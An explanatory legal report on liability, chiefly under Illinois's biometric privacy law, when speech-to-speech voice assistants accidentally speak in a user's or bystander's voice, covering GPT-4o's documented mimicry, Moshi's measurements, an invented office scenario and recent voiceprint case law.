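# Legal liability when an AI assistant reproduces its user's voice without consent

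## How an assistant comes to speak in its user's voice

A voice assistant normally answers spoken requests in a preset voice that the developer has approved, usually one made from recordings of a paid actor. Occasionally, an assistant has briefly answered in the voice of the person talking to it. This is called accidental voice replication, which occurs when an assistant produces speech in the voice of a user or bystander without anyone asking for it or intending it.

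The party liable for the copy could be the developer, which builds the speech model, or the deployer, which offers it to users in a product. These may be the same company. No court appears to have ruled on these exact facts, so lawyers have to argue from biometric data and privacy statutes, negligence rules, cases about similar events, and the right of publicity (a right under US state law to control commercial use of one's identity, which in many states includes one's voice). Most of these rules apply to a particular act, such as collecting a voice or putting it to commercial use, so the order of events inside the assistant matters a good deal.

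### The GPT-4o case

The best-documented incident dates from 2024. On 8 August, OpenAI published the *GPT-4o System Card*, the safety report for the model that then ran ChatGPT's voice mode. OpenAI wrote that during testing the model would in rare instances "unintentionally generate an output emulating the user's voice". The company attached a recording in which the model bursts out with "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice that resembles the tester's.

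The tester was a red teamer, one of more than 100 outsiders whom OpenAI had engaged to look for faults between March and June 2024. They tested successive versions of the model, with safeguards at different stages of completion. OpenAI did not state which version produced the clip, how many such instances there were or how long they lasted. In response, it trained the model further on examples in the preset voices and added an output classifier, a separate program that checks generated audio and stops it if the voice is not the preset one. OpenAI rated the remaining risk with the classifier in place as minimal, but also wrote that unintentional voice generation "still exists as a weakness of the model". The model could therefore still produce copies, and OpenAI depended on the classifier to catch them. Press reports at the time, including The Decoder's *GPT-4o's unexpected party trick* and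 TechRadar's *It's not an echo*, relied on OpenAI's own account.

In July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's voice mode around a new model, GPT-Live-1, according to Ubergizmo's *Finally, ChatGPT Voice Will Stop Interrupting You Mid-Sentence* (2026). *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes a mode that acknowledges users while they are still speaking. OpenAI's 2024 admission concerned GPT-4o and does not establish whether its successor behaves the same way.

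Later reports of the same fault are scarce and anecdotal. The most direct one comes from a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, titled *Creepy bug of Realtime API + Function Calling*, that ran into the summer of 2025. The Realtime API is the service other firms use to build products on OpenAI's speech models. Programmers in the thread complained that the audio differed from the written transcript, with extra sentences, repetitions and a sudden switch from Russian to Japanese. One added that sometimes "the AI mimics the users voice". The post included no recording of the mimicry, and nobody from OpenAI confirmed it in the thread.

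Meanwhile, this type of product has spread. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) counts OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni among the leading voice systems in commercial use. Being on that list does not show whether a system copies its users' voices. A published measurement of such copying exists for Moshi, an open research model from the French laboratory Kyutai, and Moshi's documentation explains how the copying can arise.

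### From sound to tokens and back

Older assistants are chains of separate programs. A speech recogniser turns the user's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech program reads the reply aloud. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) criticises this design because it is slow and because converting speech to text discards everything that is not words, such as emotion and accent. That loss also protects the user, because a text-to-speech program that receives only text has no sample of the user's voice to imitate.

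A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio within one network, without reducing the speech to text alone. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o worked this way, with the same neural network processing all inputs and outputs. OpenAI's system card does not explain how GPT-4o encodes sound, so the explanation below uses Moshi, another speech-to-speech model, instead.

Moshi first cuts the incoming sound into steps of 80 milliseconds and describes each step with eight whole numbers, called audio tokens. The model processes and predicts these tokens as a text model does pieces of words. Each number points to an entry in a table that the encoder learned during training. One of the eight mainly carries the content of the speech, while the other seven carry acoustic detail in layers, each encoding what the coarser ones left out. This detail lets a model reproduce arbitrary voices and recording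 conditions. A decoder turns the numbers back into sound. Four seconds of speech become 50 steps, or 400 audio tokens.

The tokens then enter the model's context, the running record it uses to predict what comes next. GPT-4o's context began with a system message, set-up material that the user does not see, in which OpenAI placed a sample of the preset voice. The user's speech and the model's replies follow. *Realtime conversations*, OpenAI's developer guide, describes the same arrangement for its present service, with one conversation holding both the user's items and the model's. The preset sample and the user's voice are therefore in the same record, encoded in the same way.

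From this record the model computes a probability for every possible next token:

P(next token | all tokens so far)

The model picks one token, adds it to the record and repeats the calculation. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes models of this family as learning the joint distribution of text and speech, which is why a single system can understand and generate both. The choice of token usually involves some chance, controlled by a setting called temperature. At the usual settings, a model will occasionally choose a low-probability token. This method therefore produces rare slips, and more of them as use grows. If, purely for illustration, a model slipped into the user's voice once in a million replies, a service that gives ten million replies a day would copy a user's voice ten times a day.

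Such a system is naturally prone to continuing in the wrong voice. To speak in the preset voice, the model has to copy a speaker's characteristics from a sample in its context. The user's speech is another sample in the same context, often a longer and more recent one. Further training makes the preset voice far more probable, but the model can still copy other voices because the product depends on that underlying ability. In recorded speech, when someone stops mid-sentence, the next sound is very often the same person finishing it. A model that has learned this pattern may complete the user's turn instead of beginning its own. OpenAI's clip, in which the model continues a sentence in something like the tester's voice, is consistent with this explanation. A few tokens in the wrong voice make more of the same likelier, so the slip can last for seconds.

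Défossez and colleagues tested Moshi for precisely this fault. They generated 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a second, synthetic speaker. For each stretch of Moshi's speech they computed a speaker embedding, a list of numbers derived from speech so that recordings of one person lie close together. They compared it with an early sample of Moshi's own voice and with one of the other speaker's. Closeness here means cosine similarity: for two embeddings u and v,

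similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which approaches 1 as the two lists point in the same direction. In 10,249 stretches Moshi's voice lay closer to its own sample. In 133, or 1.3 percent, it lay closer to the other speaker's.

That is more than one stretch per hour of conversation, in a model that keeps the user's audio and its own in separate streams. The figure may overstate mimicry, because the test recorded only which of two voice samples was closer, and a stretch can be closer to the other speaker's voice without any listener taking it for a copy. The embedding can also be unreliable for short or noisy stretches. The researchers found no drift towards the other voice as conversations went on, and concluded that training with one consistent voice was enough to make the model robust. That is a fair engineering reading of 98.7 percent, but a lawyer would note that the developers of a speech-to-speech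 model had identified mimicry of the user as a risk, and measured it, by October 2024.

### What OpenAI documented and what others infer

OpenAI never published a full causal explanation, but it disclosed more than most retellings suggest. Its test material for the output classifier included clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt in its reply, so OpenAI itself has documented copying from the context. In a footnote that appears in the web edition of the system card but not the PDF, OpenAI also reported that it had "correlated some instances" with short, often inaudible voice messages, such as those produced when someone uses the assistant hands-free while driving or coughs. It added that spoken conversations contain more turns than written ones and that the turns are more often cut off or malformed.

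This is a correlation, and it applies to some of the cases. OpenAI separately described anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the model's safety behaviour in general, but that passage does not concern voices. In the forum thread *Creepy bug of Realtime API + Function Calling*, one participant suggested that blank or very poor input audio can confuse the model. This fits the account of prediction given above, because an inaudible message leaves the model with little to answer and plenty of the user's earlier speech to continue. It remains an inference, and nobody outside OpenAI has the recordings needed to test it on GPT-4o.

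The footnote still matters legally because a company that has linked a fault to ordinary behaviour, such as coughing or driving, will find it hard to blame the fault on strange or hostile use.

### Five acts

"The assistant copied her voice" compresses five acts, and a law that covers one of them may leave the others alone.

First, a microphone records the user and the deployer's software sends the audio to a server. Newer assistants are full-duplex, meaning they listen and speak at the same time. *PACE* (2026) explains that the microphone in these systems stays on while the assistant's own audio is playing. It picks up coughs, half-sentences and other people. *IRAF* (2026), a paper on noise in these systems, describes how speech from someone nearby can leak into the user's microphone, after which the model treats it as part of the user's request. The legal issues at this stage are notice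 and consent, including the consent of people who never opened an account.

The server then encodes the sound in every conversation, whether or not the assistant ever reproduces the user's voice. *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) tested how much of the speaker's identity survives this encoding by trying to recognise users from the internal states of two assistants, Moshi and SALM-Duplex. It measured the equal error rate, which is the rate of mistakes when a recognition system is set to accept strangers as often as it rejects the right person. Guessing gives 50 percent and perfect recognition gives 0. The rate was 6.4 percent for Moshi and 28.5 percent for SALM-Duplex. Getting these results required a recognition test, which an assistant doesn't need to run to hold a conversation. The distinction between data that could identify a person and data that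 somebody uses for that purpose comes up again in the dispute over what counts as a voiceprint, a term that the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) uses but does not define.

This event is unusual because the assistant generates speech that sounds like a real person but that the person never spoke. If the output classifier reacts in time, the copy exists on a server for only a fraction of a second and no one hears it. Recent US bills and statutes call a realistic computer-generated copy of a person's voice or likeness a "digital replica," and liability depends largely on whether a given law forbids making one or only using it.

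Playback is a separate step from generation, and systems can fail to track it. *PACE* describes generation, network delivery, playback and the listener's perception as processes that run side by side, so the reply a model has generated may differ from the reply a user could have heard. The last point the system can observe is playback on the user's device. A company can therefore establish from its logs that four seconds of audio played, but not that anyone listened or recognised the voice.

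The fifth act is storing what remains of the conversation or using it for later training. A transcript is poor evidence that an assistant copied a voice, because a sentence reads the same in the copied voice as in the preset one. In December 2025, developers on OpenAI's forum discussed speech and text that did not belong in their calls, in a thread titled *[BUG] Realtime API*. One company had a recording of stray speech that was missing from its transcript. Another had kept no recordings and could not establish what its callers had heard. Keeping the audio preserves this evidence but also means storing more of people's voices.

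Stored audio can be used to train the next model, which can then reproduce it. Défossez and colleagues took the 16-second segment that occurred most often in their training audio and had an early version of the model generate 100,000 clips. At ordinary sampling temperatures, between 0.13 and 0.19 percent of the clips reproduced the segment exactly. When they supplied its first three seconds as a prompt, the model completed it more than 98 percent of the time. After they removed frequently repeated segments from the training data, the exact copies disappeared. One user's few minutes of speech would be repeated far less often in a large collection, so the risk to any single person is much smaller than these figures. But the researchers counted only exact copies, and a model could reproduce the sound of a voice without repeating a recording.

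### How the accident differs from cloning

Deliberate voice cloning relies on much the same technical ability. *MimicLM* (2026) presents a system that imitates a speaker from a three-second sample, and a user who talks to an assistant for a minute supplies twenty times as much audio. Someone who deliberately clones a voice selects a target, obtains a sample and has a use for the result, but nobody makes those choices when an assistant reproduces a voice by accident. The user provides the sample by using the product as its maker intended.

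Remedies designed for deliberate cloning are poorly suited to accidental copying. *MimicLM* first recommends verifying the speaker and obtaining consent before anyone clones a voice. But nobody requests an accidental copy, so the only time to ask for consent is when the user first switches on the microphone and has no reason to expect one. Intent is also hard to prove, because the developer intended the assistant to speak in an actor's voice.

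### Ana and Ben

This report uses one invented example for every branch of the law. Ana works in an office in Illinois, where individuals can sue under the state's biometric statute. She is talking to an assistant on her computer while her colleague Ben speaks nearby. Ana has an account and accepted the deployer's ordinary terms. Ben is a bystander, with no account and no terms accepted. The deployer rents the speech model from a developer, which is a common arrangement. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* gives the property site Zillow as an example of a company building an assistant on OpenAI's models. In the middle of a reply, the assistant speaks in Ana's voice for four seconds and then returns to its preset voice.

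The facts can vary in four ways.

| Variant | Whose voice | Who hears it | What is different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana alone | Ana's | Ana, on headphones | The copy reaches no outsider |
| Customer on the line | Ana's | A customer in a call that the assistant has joined | The customer may believe that Ana is speaking |
| Ben's voice | Ben's | Ana | The person copied has no contract with anyone involved |
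| Another session | Ana's | A stranger using the same service elsewhere | Ana may never learn of it |

When a customer is on the line, the assistant's words matter as well as its voice, because four seconds is long enough to agree to a price. The December 2025 thread contains a partly similar case from a real call. A firm that supplies technology to car dealers reported that its assistant, while waiting for data, broke off and told a caller about a promotion at work and a dead father. The caller said this was weird, and the assistant agreed and resumed. The developer did not report that the voice resembled anyone's, but the stray speech did reach an outsider during a business call.

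The same mechanism explains Ben's variant. If his speech leaks into Ana's microphone, as *IRAF* describes, it enters the context as tokens alongside hers, and the model can continue his voice as readily as hers. The deployer may not know that two people were speaking.

The last variant, in which Ana's voice turns up in a stranger's session, is the most speculative, because her speech is only in her own session and the model could not have copied it from the stranger's context. It would take a fault that mixed up two customers' data, a later model trained on her recordings, or a chance resemblance in a system able to generate almost any voice. Developers in *[BUG] Realtime API* suspected a mix-up after finding computer code and fragments of a role-playing game in transcripts of unrelated calls. A member of OpenAI's team asked for the details by email, and the thread records no finding. Models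 also produce irrelevant material without any such fault, so the stray text does not prove that one customer's data reached another. Ana would first have to show which of the three explanations was correct, using evidence that only the companies hold.

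## When voice data becomes a voiceprint under Illinois law

If Ana sued, her lawyer would probably start with BIPA. She could bring the claim without proving that anyone overheard the copy or that it had cost her money. BIPA's consent rule also applies from the start of the conversation, when the deployer takes in Ana's voice, well before the assistant copies it. But BIPA protects voiceprints without defining them, so her claim depends on whether the numbers a speech model computes from her voice are a voiceprint or just another way of storing a recording.

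### Definitions and duties

BIPA covers "biometric identifiers" and "biometric information". An identifier is a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. Biometric information is any information based on an identifier and used to identify an individual, regardless of how a company captured, converted or stored it. The Act excludes photographs, writing samples, signatures and several other items from the definition of an identifier, but it does not exclude audio recordings.

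The phrase "used to identify an individual" appears in the law's definition of biometric information but not in its definition of a biometric identifier. In Martell v. X, a 2024 Illinois case about photographs, the plaintiff argued that an identifier therefore need not identify anybody. The judge rejected the argument, according to Inside Privacy's *Illinois Federal Court Dismisses BIPA Suit Against X*. The same month, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reasoned that an identifier in ordinary English is something that identifies.

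Section 15 of the Act attaches these duties to both kinds of data:

| Part | Duty | Where it could apply to a voice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 15(a) | Publish a retention policy, and destroy the data once its purpose is met or within three years of the person's last interaction, whichever comes first | Stored tokens or embeddings, if they are voiceprints |
| 15(b) | Inform the person in writing and obtain a written release before collecting the data | The moment a user or bystander first speaks |
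| 15(c) | Do not sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from the data | A model built so closely on people's voice data that selling the model spreads the data |
| 15(d) | Do not disclose the data without consent or another ground listed in the Act | A deployer passing data to a developer |
| 15(e) | Protect the data with the care that is reasonable in the industry, and at least as well as other confidential information | A fault that mixes up two customers' sessions |

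Parts (a) and (b) matter most in the voice cases. A company that believes it holds only recordings usually publishes no biometric retention policy and asks nobody for a release. If a court later decides the data were voiceprints, the company has breached both parts for every Illinois user.

### Why a recording alone is not enough

The leading case on voices is Delgado v. Meta. Natalie Delgado, an Illinois resident who had dictated texts, sent audio messages and made calls through Facebook's Messenger, sued in August 2023. Meta's main defence was that it had only recorded her voice. The distinction between a recording and a voiceprint has wide support. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm that advises employers, describes a voiceprint as the product of software analysing features such as pitch, tone and cadence to identify or distinguish a speaker.

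In a brief asking an Illinois court to dismiss a suit by musicians, Google (2026) cites *Black's Law Dictionary*, which defines a voiceprint as a pattern made by a machine that measures vocal sounds to identify a speaker. The brief also cites a 2017 Illinois Attorney General opinion that similarly uses the phrase "record of mechanical measurement". That opinion concerned access to public records, so it offers guidance on BIPA but does not settle the Act's meaning.

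The Act's treatment of faces also supports the distinction between a recording and a voiceprint. The Act exempts photographs but covers scans of face geometry, even though software can make a scan from a photograph. An audio recording is similar to a photograph in this respect. The analogy is imperfect because the Act has no express exemption for recordings. Still, treating every recording as a voiceprint would be impractical, since a dentist with an answering machine would need a written release from each caller.

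Judge Susan Illston is hearing Delgado's case against Meta in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), she found that Delgado had alleged more than recording, so she did not have to settle the point. The complaint relied on a patent that Facebook applied for in 2016 and received in March 2020, which describes analysing a user's speech to produce a digital voiceprint and then recognising the user from it. It also relied on a privacy notice in which Meta told US users that it might collect "voice recordings which may be used to identify you". Meta objected that owning a patent does not prove that a company uses the invention. Illston left that question for later, because at that stage Delgado only had to make her claim plausible.

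Meta also argued that California law governed the dispute because its terms of service named that law. Illston applied Illinois law anyway, reasoning that BIPA expresses a fundamental policy of Illinois and that California's privacy statute gives Illinois residents no comparable protection. A similar clause in the terms Ana accepted would therefore probably not defeat her claim.

### From actual use to capability

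Meta also argued that it had never used Delgado's recordings to identify her. This argument would be strong under the dictionary definition, which includes the purpose of identifying a speaker. An assistant's developer would have an even stronger argument, since it encodes speech to hold a conversation.

Federal courts in Illinois, however, had already moved away from a test based on the company's purpose. In Hazlitt v. Apple (2020), a case about face scans in Apple's Photos app, a judge held that BIPA can apply even when a company does not use the scans to identify anyone, so long as it could. Other judges took the same approach to voices, defining a voiceprint as data unique to an individual that could identify that person, and Illston followed them in 2024.

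Four months later, the Ninth Circuit applied the capability test in Meta's favour. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends had uploaded photographs of him. Facebook's tag-suggestion software computed a "face signature" from each face, a string of numbers representing that particular image. Mintz's *String Of Numbers Or Identifier* (2024) explains that the feature compared faces in new photographs with known photographs of Facebook's users. The court found Hazlitt persuasive. It concluded from the evidence on how Meta created, used and stored the signatures that they could not identify a person, and it upheld judgment for Meta. Hunton's *Ninth Circuit Holds Face Signatures Used for Photo Tag Suggestions* notes that Zellmer lost his claims under both the retention and the consent provisions.

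Under Zellmer, a company can make a numerical description of someone's body without making a biometric identifier. But Meta won that case after both sides had exchanged documents, using evidence about a particular system. A company that wants the same result for audio tokens has to prove what its own system can and cannot do.

In Delgado, the parties next fought over how much of that evidence Meta had to produce. Meta offered information only about technology that it had "set up" to analyse the voices of Illinois users on Facebook or Messenger. It argued that BIPA does not extend to tools that could turn a recording into other data that could then identify someone. In her *Order Re: Discovery Dispute* (2025), Illston rejected this limit because whether the data could identify a person was a fundamental issue in the case. She left the merits of Meta's argument for the next stage.

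That stage was summary judgment, when a judge can end a case if the evidence leaves no factual dispute for a jury. At a hearing on 15 May 2026, Illston said she was inclined to rule against Meta, according to *Meta Fights Uphill To Nix BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* (Atkins, 2026). MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026) reports that she ruled against Meta that month and unsealed the decision on 25 June.

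Barnes & Thornburg's account of the ruling highlights two pieces of evidence that together allowed a jury to find that Meta could connect a voice to a name. Meta had systems that linked recordings to user accounts, and probabilistic matching systems, which estimate how likely it is that different records belong to one person. Meta replied that it had never enrolled Delgado. In a voice-login system, a user enrols by supplying a voice sample for the system to store under her name. Illston held that the lack of enrolment did not defeat the claim, because a company may be able to identify a speaker by other means.

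She did not find that Meta had made voiceprints, and she declined to "precisely delineate at what point voice data transforms" from a recording into a voiceprint. That is the question that matters for speech models, and it remains open in the most advanced voiceprint case in the country.

Meta asked for permission to appeal immediately, arguing that the issue was purely legal. Delgado's lawyers replied that Illston had left factual questions for a jury and that the appeals court had nothing to interpret, according to MLex's *Meta shouldn't get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints, plaintiffs say* (2026). On 23 July, Illston refused permission. MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026) quotes her as saying that Zellmer had already supplied the controlling standard. The Ninth Circuit is therefore unlikely to refine the test before a trial or a settlement.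 Every ruling described here comes from a federal court, and only the Illinois Supreme Court can definitively interpret an Illinois statute.

### Rulings that ask for more

Other judges also ask only whether the data could identify the plaintiff, but they dismiss claims that don't explain how the defendant's technology would do so. In Martell, X used Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which computes a "hash", a short code representing an uploaded picture. The plaintiff said that making the hash required a scan of his face. Judge Sunil Harjani replied that a code unique to a picture might represent the whole picture and reveal nothing about the geometry of a face in it.

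Judge Georgia Alexakis dismissed Hooks v. CloudSpotter, an April 2026 case about photographs taken at university events, because the plaintiff had not adequately alleged that the company collected biometric identifiers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Northwestern University Defeats Biometric Suit Over Event Photos* (2026). According to Google's brief, he had failed to explain how the software worked. Google also relies on Clarke v. Aveda (2023), which required plaintiffs to allege that the defendant was capable of identifying them from the data, and on G.T. v. Samsung (2024), which held that the data must be capable of recognising a person's identity, not simply a feature.

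These rulings are closer to Delgado than the headlines suggest. Illston cited Daichendt v. CVS (2022) to show that a plaintiff need not allege actual identification, while Google cites the same decision to show that a plaintiff must allege the capability to identify. Most of the narrower rulings concern photographs, and the outcome in several depended on a complaint that described the technology poorly. A plaintiff who can describe a speech model in detail, using its developer's publications, starts in a better position.

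The decided case closest to Ana's is Carpenter v. McDonald's (2022), which involved an automated voice assistant that took drive-through orders. The customer relied on a patent for the technology, and the judge found it reasonable to infer, "though far from proven", that the system mechanically analysed customers' voices in a way that collected a voiceprint. The judge let the claim under section 15(b) go ahead but dismissed the claim that McDonald's had unlawfully disclosed the data. Carpenter shows that ordinary use of a voice assistant can support a BIPA claim at the outset. The customer did not have to show that the restaurant knew who was ordering. However, the judge was ruling on a complaint and had to assume that the customer's facts were true, so the ruling does not establish what the assistant did.

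Courts have not settled how much a company may add to the data before the data "could" identify someone. If the data had to identify a person on its own, almost nothing would qualify, since even a fingerprint cannot identify anyone until someone compares it with a known person's print. If it were enough that a company could run a recording through publicly available software, every recording would be a voiceprint, and the distinction most courts accept between the two would disappear. Delgado falls between these extremes because the evidence concerned account links and matching systems that Meta already had. Limiting the test to what a company already has is sensible, although Illston did not expressly adopt that limit.

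### Are tokens or embeddings voiceprints?

The copied voice is itself good evidence for Ana. The assistant spoke for four seconds in her voice, using words she never said. A recording can only replay what she said, so the model must have represented what is distinctive about her voice in a form that it can combine with other words. Google objects to the musicians' suit on the ground that they identify no step at which anyone isolated their vocal characteristics. Ana's evidence helps answer that objection because new speech in her voice is hard to explain without such a step.

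The deployer would answer that a speech model can reproduce a voice without identifying the speaker, just as a photocopier can reproduce a signature without identifying the signer. Under the reasoning in G.T. v. Samsung, the model has captured a feature of Ana but has not identified her. A stranger who heard the copy could not name her from it either.

Whether voice data counts as a voiceprint probably depends on the kind of data. Audio tokens look most like a recording because they carry Ana's words, her voice and the noise of her office together. An MP3 file also compresses speech and preserves the speaker's voice, but people don't ordinarily call it a voiceprint. Tokens fit part of the Attorney General's definition because they are numbers that a machine derived by measuring sound, but the same is true of any digital recording. Without some further means of recognising speakers, tokens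 probably count as recordings rather than voiceprints.

Ana has a better argument based on the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing the tokens, because software can recognise speakers from them. *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* reports a 6.4 percent error rate for Moshi. At that rate, a comparison with 1,000 strangers would wrongly accept about 64 of them, so the method would be poor at finding Ana among all of a company's customers. It would work much better for checking whether the person speaking on Ana's account was Ana, because the account narrows the comparison to one person. The account links in Delgado matter so much because they supply the name, which leaves less to prove from the voice data.

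A deployer has two good replies to this. If it has no recognition software, it could argue that it lacks the capability to identify people by voice. It could also argue that the login had already identified Ana, so her voice did not identify anybody. The second reply is weaker than it sounds, because the capability test concerns what the company could do with the voice. A company with labelled recordings of Ana could use them to recognise her when she speaks on somebody else's account.

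A speaker embedding is the kind of voice data most likely to count as a voiceprint, because engineers design it to tell speakers apart. An embedding stored under Ana's account, with software for comparing it with others, meets both the dictionary definition and the capability test. An embedding computed from one clip and immediately discarded is harder to classify. Like the face signature in Zellmer, it is a string of numbers derived from a single sample, and a court would want to know whether the company had anything to compare it with.

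An assistant can hold a conversation without computing embeddings, but some safeguards against copying may need them. A program that compares the assistant's speech with the user's must first measure the user's voice. A developer that uses one without a release could turn a doubtful BIPA claim into a strong one. Comparing the output only with the preset voice carries less risk, although if the assistant copies the user's voice, the program will be measuring a close imitation of it.

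### Any breach happens at capture

Section 15(b) requires a company to give notice and obtain a release before it collects a voiceprint. If encoding Ana's speech creates a voiceprint, a deployer without a release breaches the Act as soon as it encodes her first words. The four seconds of copied speech come later and don't add to that breach, which would have occurred even if the assistant had used the preset voice throughout.

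The claim would therefore belong to every Illinois user whose speech the system encoded in the same way, including the great majority who never heard a copy of their voice. A user who did hear one has better evidence of what the model can do, but not a stronger claim under section 15(b). An occasional fault in the output could thus reveal a practice that affects all of the companies' Illinois users. Using a classifier to block every copy would not remove the liability, because the system would still encode users' speech in the same way.

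Most of the four variants of the example therefore make little difference here. Ana might add a claim for unlawful disclosure under section 15(d) when a customer hears the copy on a call, but the customer receives sound, and if a recording is not a voiceprint, an imitation played aloud is probably not one either. A deployer that sends stored embeddings to another company is more clearly at risk under section 15(d).

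If Ana's voice turns up in a stranger's session, section 15(c), which bans profiting from biometric data, may apply. Illston dismissed Delgado's claim under that section because using biometric data to improve a company's products is not enough to violate it. She contrasted a case against Amazon in which the court accepted that a face-recognition product might incorporate people's biometric data so thoroughly that marketing the product spread the data. Ana could argue that her case resembled the Amazon case if she could prove that a later model had learned her voice from her recordings and could speak in it to paying customers.

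It is less clear which company collects the voiceprint when the deployer rents its model from a developer. Google's brief cites decisions that require a company to take some active step to obtain biometric data, and under which merely holding material that someone could process into such data is not enough. In Ana's case, the deployer captures the sound and the developer's model encodes it. The deployer can point out that the developer takes the step that might create a voiceprint, while the developer can point out that Ana deals only with the deployer, which is therefore better placed to ask for her release.

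Ben has signed nothing and seen no notice, so the deployer has no release to rely on if the assistant captured his voiceprint. But he first has to prove that it did, and because the deployer has no account in his name, it is harder for him to show that anyone could identify him from his voice. Zellmer was also a non-user, and he lost. However, Illston allowed Delgado to pursue claims about voices that Meta allegedly collected through other people's devices. Facebook's patent describes a device in Marsha's house that recognises her visitor, Jan, from a voiceprint and their connection on the social network. An office assistant with access to a staff directory might be able to identify Ben in a similar way. Barnes & Thornburg warns employers that linking recordings to employee records may bring them under the Act.

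Both also face an argument about geography. Ana's microphone is in Illinois, but the server that encodes her speech may be elsewhere. In a 2026 ruling, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, limited BIPA's reach over voice technology that operates outside Illinois. The law firm Morgan Lewis, quoted in Beecher Local's *Biometrics privacy law's territorial reach limited, appeals court says* (2026), reads the ruling to mean that a plaintiff's presence in Illinois is not enough by itself. It would help Ana to stress what happened in Illinois, including the capture of her voice on an office computer there. Illston's choice-of-law ruling would not answer the geography argument, because it concerned which state's law applied, not where Meta collected the data.

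### The suits over voice training

Several groups of plaintiffs now argue that companies cannot build speech-generating AI without taking voiceprints. Their suits concern recordings used for training, whereas Ana supplied her voice in conversation, but both situations raise the question of whether a model creates a voiceprint when it processes a voice.

The largest group of cases began in May 2026. Journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators from Illinois filed separate class actions against Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, ElevenLabs, Adobe and Samsung. The plaintiffs include the broadcast journalists Carol Marin and Philip Rogers and the podcaster Yohance Lacour, according to Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI*. They allege that the companies gathered recordings from the internet and elsewhere, extracted voiceprints from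 them and built commercial products, all without notice, written consent or a published retention policy. The Google products they name include Gemini Live, a voice assistant.

Loevy's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026), drafted by the plaintiffs' law firm, defines a voiceprint broadly as a mathematical capture of pitch, timbre and resonance, together with habits of speech such as accent and cadence. A court that adopted this definition would probably find voiceprints in the internal states of any speech-to-speech model, and perhaps in its audio tokens. The plaintiffs also allege that a voiceprint identifies the individual, which is the part the companies dispute.

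Loevy's *Lacour v Apple Complaint* (2026) also alleges that Apple built consent and rights protections into Personal Voice, its tool for copying a user's own voice, but gave no equivalent protections to the people whose recordings trained the underlying models. If this is true, it suggests that Apple understood that voice data is sensitive. It does not establish that training extracts voiceprints, since a company may have other good reasons to ask for consent before deliberately cloning a voice.

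In late July, Google and Meta moved to dismiss the cases against them. According to Shopifreaks' *Google and Meta move to dismiss voice actors' AI training suits* (2026), Google told Judge April Perry that it trains on licensed YouTube content and that the complaint contains no facts showing that the company extracts voiceprints. Meta told Judge Steven Seeger that nothing supports the claim that it used these plaintiffs' recordings. The plaintiffs had pleaded "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for facts they suspect but cannot yet prove.

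The musicians' suit, Kogon v. Google, concerns Google's music generator, Lyria. It is before Judge Harjani, who decided Martell. The musicians allege that Google could not have built Lyria's singing voices without extracting computational representations of human voices, and that these representations are voiceprints. Google answers that, on the musicians' own account, it anonymised the recordings, cut them up and mixed them together. It also points to Magenta RealTime, a related model whose 800 million parameters anyone can download and inspect. The musicians have not identified any voiceprint in that model or any singer whom a listener could recognise from its output.

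These defences are reasonable against claims about training, but most would fail against Ana. She knows the company had her voice because she spoke to its product. Her speech entered the model's context in sequence, during a session tied to her account, without first being mixed with thousands of other voices. Inspecting the model's published parameters would not show what it computed during her conversation. Unlike the musicians, she can point to an output in which her voice is recognisable. Dismissing the training suits on these grounds would not settle her question.

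A privacy notice cited in the Kogon case is more useful to Ana than to the musicians who found it. The notice, for Google's music service ProducerAI, tells people who upload vocals that "the models may extract a biometric voiceprint from your vocal recording". Google replies in its brief that the notice applies only to recordings users upload to that service and has no connection with the plaintiffs. That is a fair answer to the musicians, but Ana is in much the same position as a user who gives her voice to a generative model, and Google used the word "voiceprint" for what such a model may extract. The notice still falls short of an admission, because companies often write notices cautiously, and it concerns a different product.

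As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on any of these three motions. The decisions since August have concerned other issues. On 28 August, the federal appeals court in Chicago held that Nuance, which supplied voice-identification technology to a financial company, was exempt from BIPA, according to ISBA's *Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026). In September, a California judge dismissed a separate voiceprint suit against Meta. MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* (2026) explains that the plaintiff, a California resident, had sued under an anti-hacking law. Kimery's *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized* (2026) reports that the judge found he had authorised the use of his data when he signed up. Delgado's BIPA case continues, and the September ruling does not weaken it, because BIPA requires a written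 release before collection.

In November, Meta asked a court to dismiss a parallel suit over facial data and AI training. According to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*, Meta argued that the plaintiffs could not show it had used their photographs, and that owning a financial services subsidiary exempted it from the Act.

### Assistants in meetings and on phones

Suits over meeting assistants are closer to Ben's situation. These programs join a call, transcribe it and often label who said what. The *Fireflies.ai Complaint* (2025), filed in an Illinois federal court on 18 December 2025, brings BIPA claims against one such service. It ties the claims to Illinois through Western Illinois Dreamers, an organisation that subscribed to the service. The plaintiff is not the subscriber, so the case may test whether an organisation's contract helps satisfy BIPA for the people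 whose voices the assistant picks up. Other plaintiffs have sued over Microsoft Teams and Zoom.

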